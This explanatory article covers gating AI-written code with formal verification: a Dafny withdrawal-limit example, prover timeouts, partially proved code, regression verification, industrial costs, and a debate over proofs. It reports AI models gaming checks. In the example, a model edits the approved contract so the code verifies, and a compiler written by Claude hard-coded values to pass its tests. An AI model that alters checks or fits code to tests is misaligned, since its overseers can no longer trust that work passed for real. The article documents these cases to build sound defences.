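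Proofs about machine code can cover more than crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, on ARM processors. One proved property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, and Lean's kernel checked them against specifications that people had approved. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and the kernel can't check whether those lines are right.

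## Using the verifier as a condition for accepting code

A gate for everyday code needs a person to approve the specification, as the Signal proofs did, and then several checks that the verifier doesn't perform. One workable order is:

1. A person approves the contract, and the gate keeps a copy that the model can't edit. This is the main chance to catch a misread request.
2. The model writes the code and annotations, running the verifier as often as its budget allows. Most ordinary bugs show up here as failed VCs.
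3. An integrity audit compares the submission with the stored contract and looks for assumed VCs, which catches shortcuts.
4. The gate verifies the submission again in a clean environment, with fixed versions of the verifier and solver. A proof fails here if it depended on leftover files, the model's own settings or a different solver version.
5. The gate runs adequacy checks on the contract and tests on the compiled program. The checks look for wrong results that the contract permits, while the tests can reveal compiler faults and slow code.
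6. The gate accepts the code, returns it to the model or sends it to a person.

Adequacy checks that need only the contract and some examples should run before the approval, when mistakes are easiest to fix. The tests should run after the proof, even if the model ran them earlier. AdaCore, which develops the SPARK verifier for the Ada language, has agents run the test suite before and after the proof step, because the agent may change the code to make it verify.

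A person should also see any submission whose author says the contract is impossible to meet, and any that passed only after hundreds of attempts.

### A withdrawal limit

Suppose a bank asks for a limit of 500 on withdrawals, and a person approves this Dafny contract:

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int)
    returns (ok: bool, rest: int)
    ensures ok <==> 0 < amount <= balance && amount <= 500
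    ensures rest == (if ok then balance - amount else balance)
```

Under this contract, a withdrawal succeeds exactly when the amount is positive and no greater than the balance or 500. The person approving it should ask whether the bank meant 500 per withdrawal or 500 per day, because the contract allows ten withdrawals of 500 in a row. A daily limit would need the day's total as another input. If the contract and the tests are based on the same misreading of the request, no later step will reveal the mistake. This example assumes that the limit applies to each withdrawal.

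The model's first body is:

```
if amount <= balance && amount <= 500 {
    return true, balance - amount;
}
return false, balance;
```

The first postcondition fails. With a balance of 50 and an amount of −100, the code reports success and returns 150, so the customer gains 100 by withdrawing a negative amount. The model then adds `requires amount > 0` to the contract. Dafny now reports no failed VCs, and the model submits the program.

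The audit rejects it because the stored contract has no precondition. This matters because the code behind the bank's web form is unverified and could pass in −100. The model then restores the contract and puts `0 < amount` in the `if` condition, and the program verifies.

After the clean run, the gate changes the limit in the code to 501 and then to 499. Both versions fail to verify, which shows that the contract fixes the limit exactly. The compiled program passes its tests, and the gate accepts it.

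### When the prover runs out of time

A timeout can't count as a pass, but before rejecting the code, the gate should rerun the verification condition in a few equivalent variants, as a repair loop should. If one of them succeeds, the model can try to make the proof faster to check before anyone merges the code.

An agent can sometimes repair proofs with little help. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes an agent that spent about an hour repairing SPARK proofs. The user then asked it to reduce the prover effort, and it got the proofs to pass with a limit of 120 seconds instead of 600.

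A time limit in seconds also makes the verdict depend on the machine's speed. Dafny can report a *resource count*, which measures the solver's work and depends only on the formula and the solver's configuration. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues use these counts to find fragile proofs by running the solver with different random seeds and flagging any VC whose count varies too much. They also found that lowering a proof's resource count is a good way to make it more stable.

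If no variant succeeds and the model can't simplify the proof, a person decides whether to supply a lemma, ask for simpler code, reject the change, or accept the component without a complete proof.

### Code with only some of its proofs

Most programs that contain verified code also contain unverified code, and the proof relies on an assumption wherever the two meet. Suppose the person had approved a different contract for `Withdraw`, with the limits as a precondition and `rest == balance - amount` as the postcondition. The body would then be a single subtraction. The verifier checks that verified callers meet the precondition, but it doesn't check the web form's code, so a request for −100 would again add money to the account.

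A runtime check at the boundary closes this gap. The web form calls a small wrapper, which rejects the request if the precondition is false. Meyer's advice against redundant checks doesn't apply, since no proof covers this caller. When verified code calls an unverified library, the runtime check tests the library's postcondition on return. According to AdaCore's *About SPARK*, programmers can have the same contract either proved or compiled into runtime assertions, so they don't have to write the condition twice.

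Some checks are too slow to leave on. A binary search in a sorted array of a million entries needs about 20 comparisons, but checking that the array is sorted takes almost a million. Other contracts can't run at all, such as a "for all" over every integer.

Runtime checks can also be used where nobody has found a proof. AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) describes a simulated rover that estimates its position from noisy sensors. An agent took about four hours to prove that the estimator has no runtime errors, such as overflow. The agent did this by adding preconditions that limit the inputs to the estimator's operations, so the calling loop had to stay within those limits.

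The engineer tried to prove that it would, through 13 predictions between one GPS reading and the next, but had to give up because of the floating-point arithmetic. In a weaker version, two postconditions remained unproved. The engineer believed they were true and had the agent guard them with runtime checks. These checks stop the program from continuing with a bad value, but somebody still has to decide what a moving rover should do when one fails.

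Users also need to know which parts have proofs. Emergence AI's *VCG* presents a system that turns an English request into a Python package and verifies each component separately in Dafny. If a proof fails, a model writes that component directly in Python. The package still ships, but calling that component produces a warning, and `PROVENANCE.md` lists the verified and unverified parts.

The main component had a Dafny proof for 95% of the problems in HumanEval, 85% in LiveCodeBench and 70% in LeetCodeDataset. Producing the labels and proofs lowered the packages' test pass rate by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with code from a single prompt to the same model.

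A plain "verified" label leaves out which property somebody proved. SPARK's assurance levels, as Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, are more informative:

| Level | What the analysis shows |
|---|---|
| Bronze | the code never reads a variable before giving it a value, and names don't clash over the same memory |
| Silver | also, no runtime errors such as overflow or an index out of range |
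| Gold | also, selected key properties hold |
| Platinum | also, every operation meets a full contract |

A label should also name any unverified components that the verified one calls.

### Edits to code without contracts

Most existing code has no contracts, and writing full ones to check a small edit would rarely be worth the effort. *Regression verification* instead compares the new version with the old one. Requiring the two to agree on everything would reject every bug fix, so *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) compares only the results that a caller can observe.

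In their example, a C function `shrink` should reduce the width and height of a box by 2, but the old version forgets the height. The new version fixes this. A caller named `usable_width` reads only the width, so the fix shouldn't affect it. A language model proposes a partial contract for the old `shrink`, which guarantees that the new width is the original width minus 2 and leaves the height open. The verifier then makes two checks:

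- **Old version:** for every input x, the old result is one that the contract allows.
- **New version:** for every input x, the new result has the same width as *every* result that the contract allows.

The old result is one of the results the contract allows, so the new result has the same width. The proof does not need a full description of `shrink`.

The model's guess can be wrong without doing any harm. If the guessed contract requires the old version to reduce the height as well, the first check fails. If it requires only that the width get smaller, the old version passes, but the second check fails because the contract allows widths that the new version doesn't return. This second failure is a false alarm rather than a false proof. The tool also looks for contradictory preconditions and reports such cases as inconclusive.

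Charalambous and colleagues tested this on 272 pairs of C programs. They first ran the comparison without contracts and then used model-written contracts on the pairs it couldn't decide:

| Method | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| with Claude Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| with Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
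| with Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

Where the tool missed a difference, in one case, its proof is still valid by its own standard, because the two versions agree whenever the old one terminates. Some of the alarms counted as false were correct, since the researchers found that the benchmark had wrongly labelled nine pairs as equivalent.

With Claude, the contracts raised the number of verdicts from 70 to 105, but 26 of the 35 added verdicts were false alarms. The other nine were all real differences, so the contracts added no correct proofs that two versions agree, which a gate would need to accept an edit without review. For now, a reported difference should lead to human review rather than automatic rejection.

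The method covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so it would miss an edit that introduces an endless loop. It also doesn't require the new version to match the old one's results on runs where the old one had a memory error or another safety fault. The test programs were small, and large C projects use features that the tool doesn't yet support.

### What verification has cost in industry

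Amazon Web Services checks every customer request with an authorization engine, which runs about a billion times per second. Chakarov and colleagues spent four years replacing the old Java engine with one written and verified in Dafny. The new engine, which Amazon put into service in 2024, is three times as fast.

A third of the effort went into writing the specification, implementation and proofs. Another third went into a new compiler that turns Dafny into readable Java, and the rest into testing. The team wrote 2,751 lines of implementation and about 13,100 lines of specification, proof and descriptions of Java libraries, or nearly five for each line of implementation. A model that wrote every proof without human help would have saved less than a third of the effort, though it might have helped with the other parts too.

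The specification had to match an old engine that nobody had fully described. Comparing an early version with the old engine on generated requests exposed 13 differences. The team later ran both engines side by side on live requests and found seven more. All seven came from the specification rather than the proofs or tools. In one, the specification had dropped milliseconds from dates, which could occasionally change whether a request was allowed. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

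Keeping the proofs working also took a lot of work. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team moved all verification to a standard cloud environment, added stability reports to code review and rewrote the most fragile proofs. The number of fragile VCs fell from 41 to 4, but the proof code in the text-handling module grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

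SPARK users often aim lower. Chapman and colleagues regard Silver as the default minimum because it rules out a common class of errors for fairly little extra effort. Air traffic controllers in the UK use iFACTS, which has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK. Its developers proved that it has no runtime errors, which involved over 120,000 VCs. The developers of SHOLIS, which helps helicopters operate safely from ships, reached Platinum on the most critical part and Silver on the rest.

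Platinum can take much more work. For a library of red-black trees, the contracts were twice as long as the code, and the *ghost code*, which exists only for specification and proof, was five times as long. Chapman and colleagues warn that many VCs in such projects pass with only one of SPARK's several provers, so a small change can make their proofs fail.

NVIDIA started using SPARK for selected firmware in 2019 and later extended it to other products. AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK* reports that NVIDIA also chose it for critical parts of DriveOS, its operating system for cars, and that the two companies published their development process for others to use. The paper is marketing material and gives no figures for cost or defects, so it shows that a large company adopted SPARK but not how much the company benefited.

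### The dispute over what proofs are worth

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that models now write code faster than people can review it. He also argues that tests can't replace proofs, because a model can fit its code to any fixed set of tests. Claude, for example, wrote a C compiler that used hard-coded values to pass its test suite.

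De Moura expects the benefit of proofs to grow with the size of the system. Two components can pass their own tests and still fail together, but if each is proved to meet a shared specification, a team can check them separately and rely on the combination. Specifications are also often easier to write than fast code, because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification.

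In Amazon's engine, for example, the specification for matching text against a wildcard pattern is a short recursive function that can take exponential time. The implementation is much faster but is 220 lines long, about half of them ghost code. Dafny proved that the two always give the same answer, so a reviewer can learn what the code does by reading the specification.

De Moura would not build this on push-button verifiers, which he says give a model only a pass or a fail to learn from and often break when the solver changes. Amazon's delays support the complaint about fragility. The complaint about feedback is less convincing, since recent models repaired many Dafny programs using the verifier's output and have often done better in Dafny than in Lean. Lean's small kernel is an advantage, though. In an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura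 adds that users can run the same proof through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified.

Alperen Keles is optimistic about formal verification but thinks people claim too much for it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that a finished proof needs no review, but the definitions, the model of the program and the prover do. Because a proof covers every input, one mistake in any of these can undermine it. By contrast, anyone can check a bug report by running the program, since it only has to show that one failure exists.

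Keles also argues that the old safeguards no longer work. When a research group announced a verified compiler, other experts reviewed the specification, and the group's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile. Models now produce verified software far faster than experts can examine it. Keles therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to state which properties of which program they proved, and what they had to trust.

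Tolmach and Klaus argue most concretely that the difficulty has moved to formal models and specifications. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real system.

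An error in a specification can be just as hard to notice. Another model had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the assumption is impossible, Lean will accept a proof of the translation even though the original statement is false.

De Moura agrees that specification becomes the central engineering task, so the disagreement is mostly about how well people can do it. One of his examples supports both sides. Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. The existing test suite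 had to check the format. But a reader can find this gap in a one-line theorem within minutes, and would need far longer to review the compression code.

Amazon's results also support both positions. All seven mismatches in live testing came from the specification, as the critics would predict. Once the specification was right, the team could optimize the code freely and never saw an optimization change an answer. De Moura's proposed targets, such as cryptography, compression and parsers, mostly have published standards that people can turn into specifications. Keles gives user interfaces as an example at the other extreme, because much of what makes them good is a matter of taste that no contract could capture.
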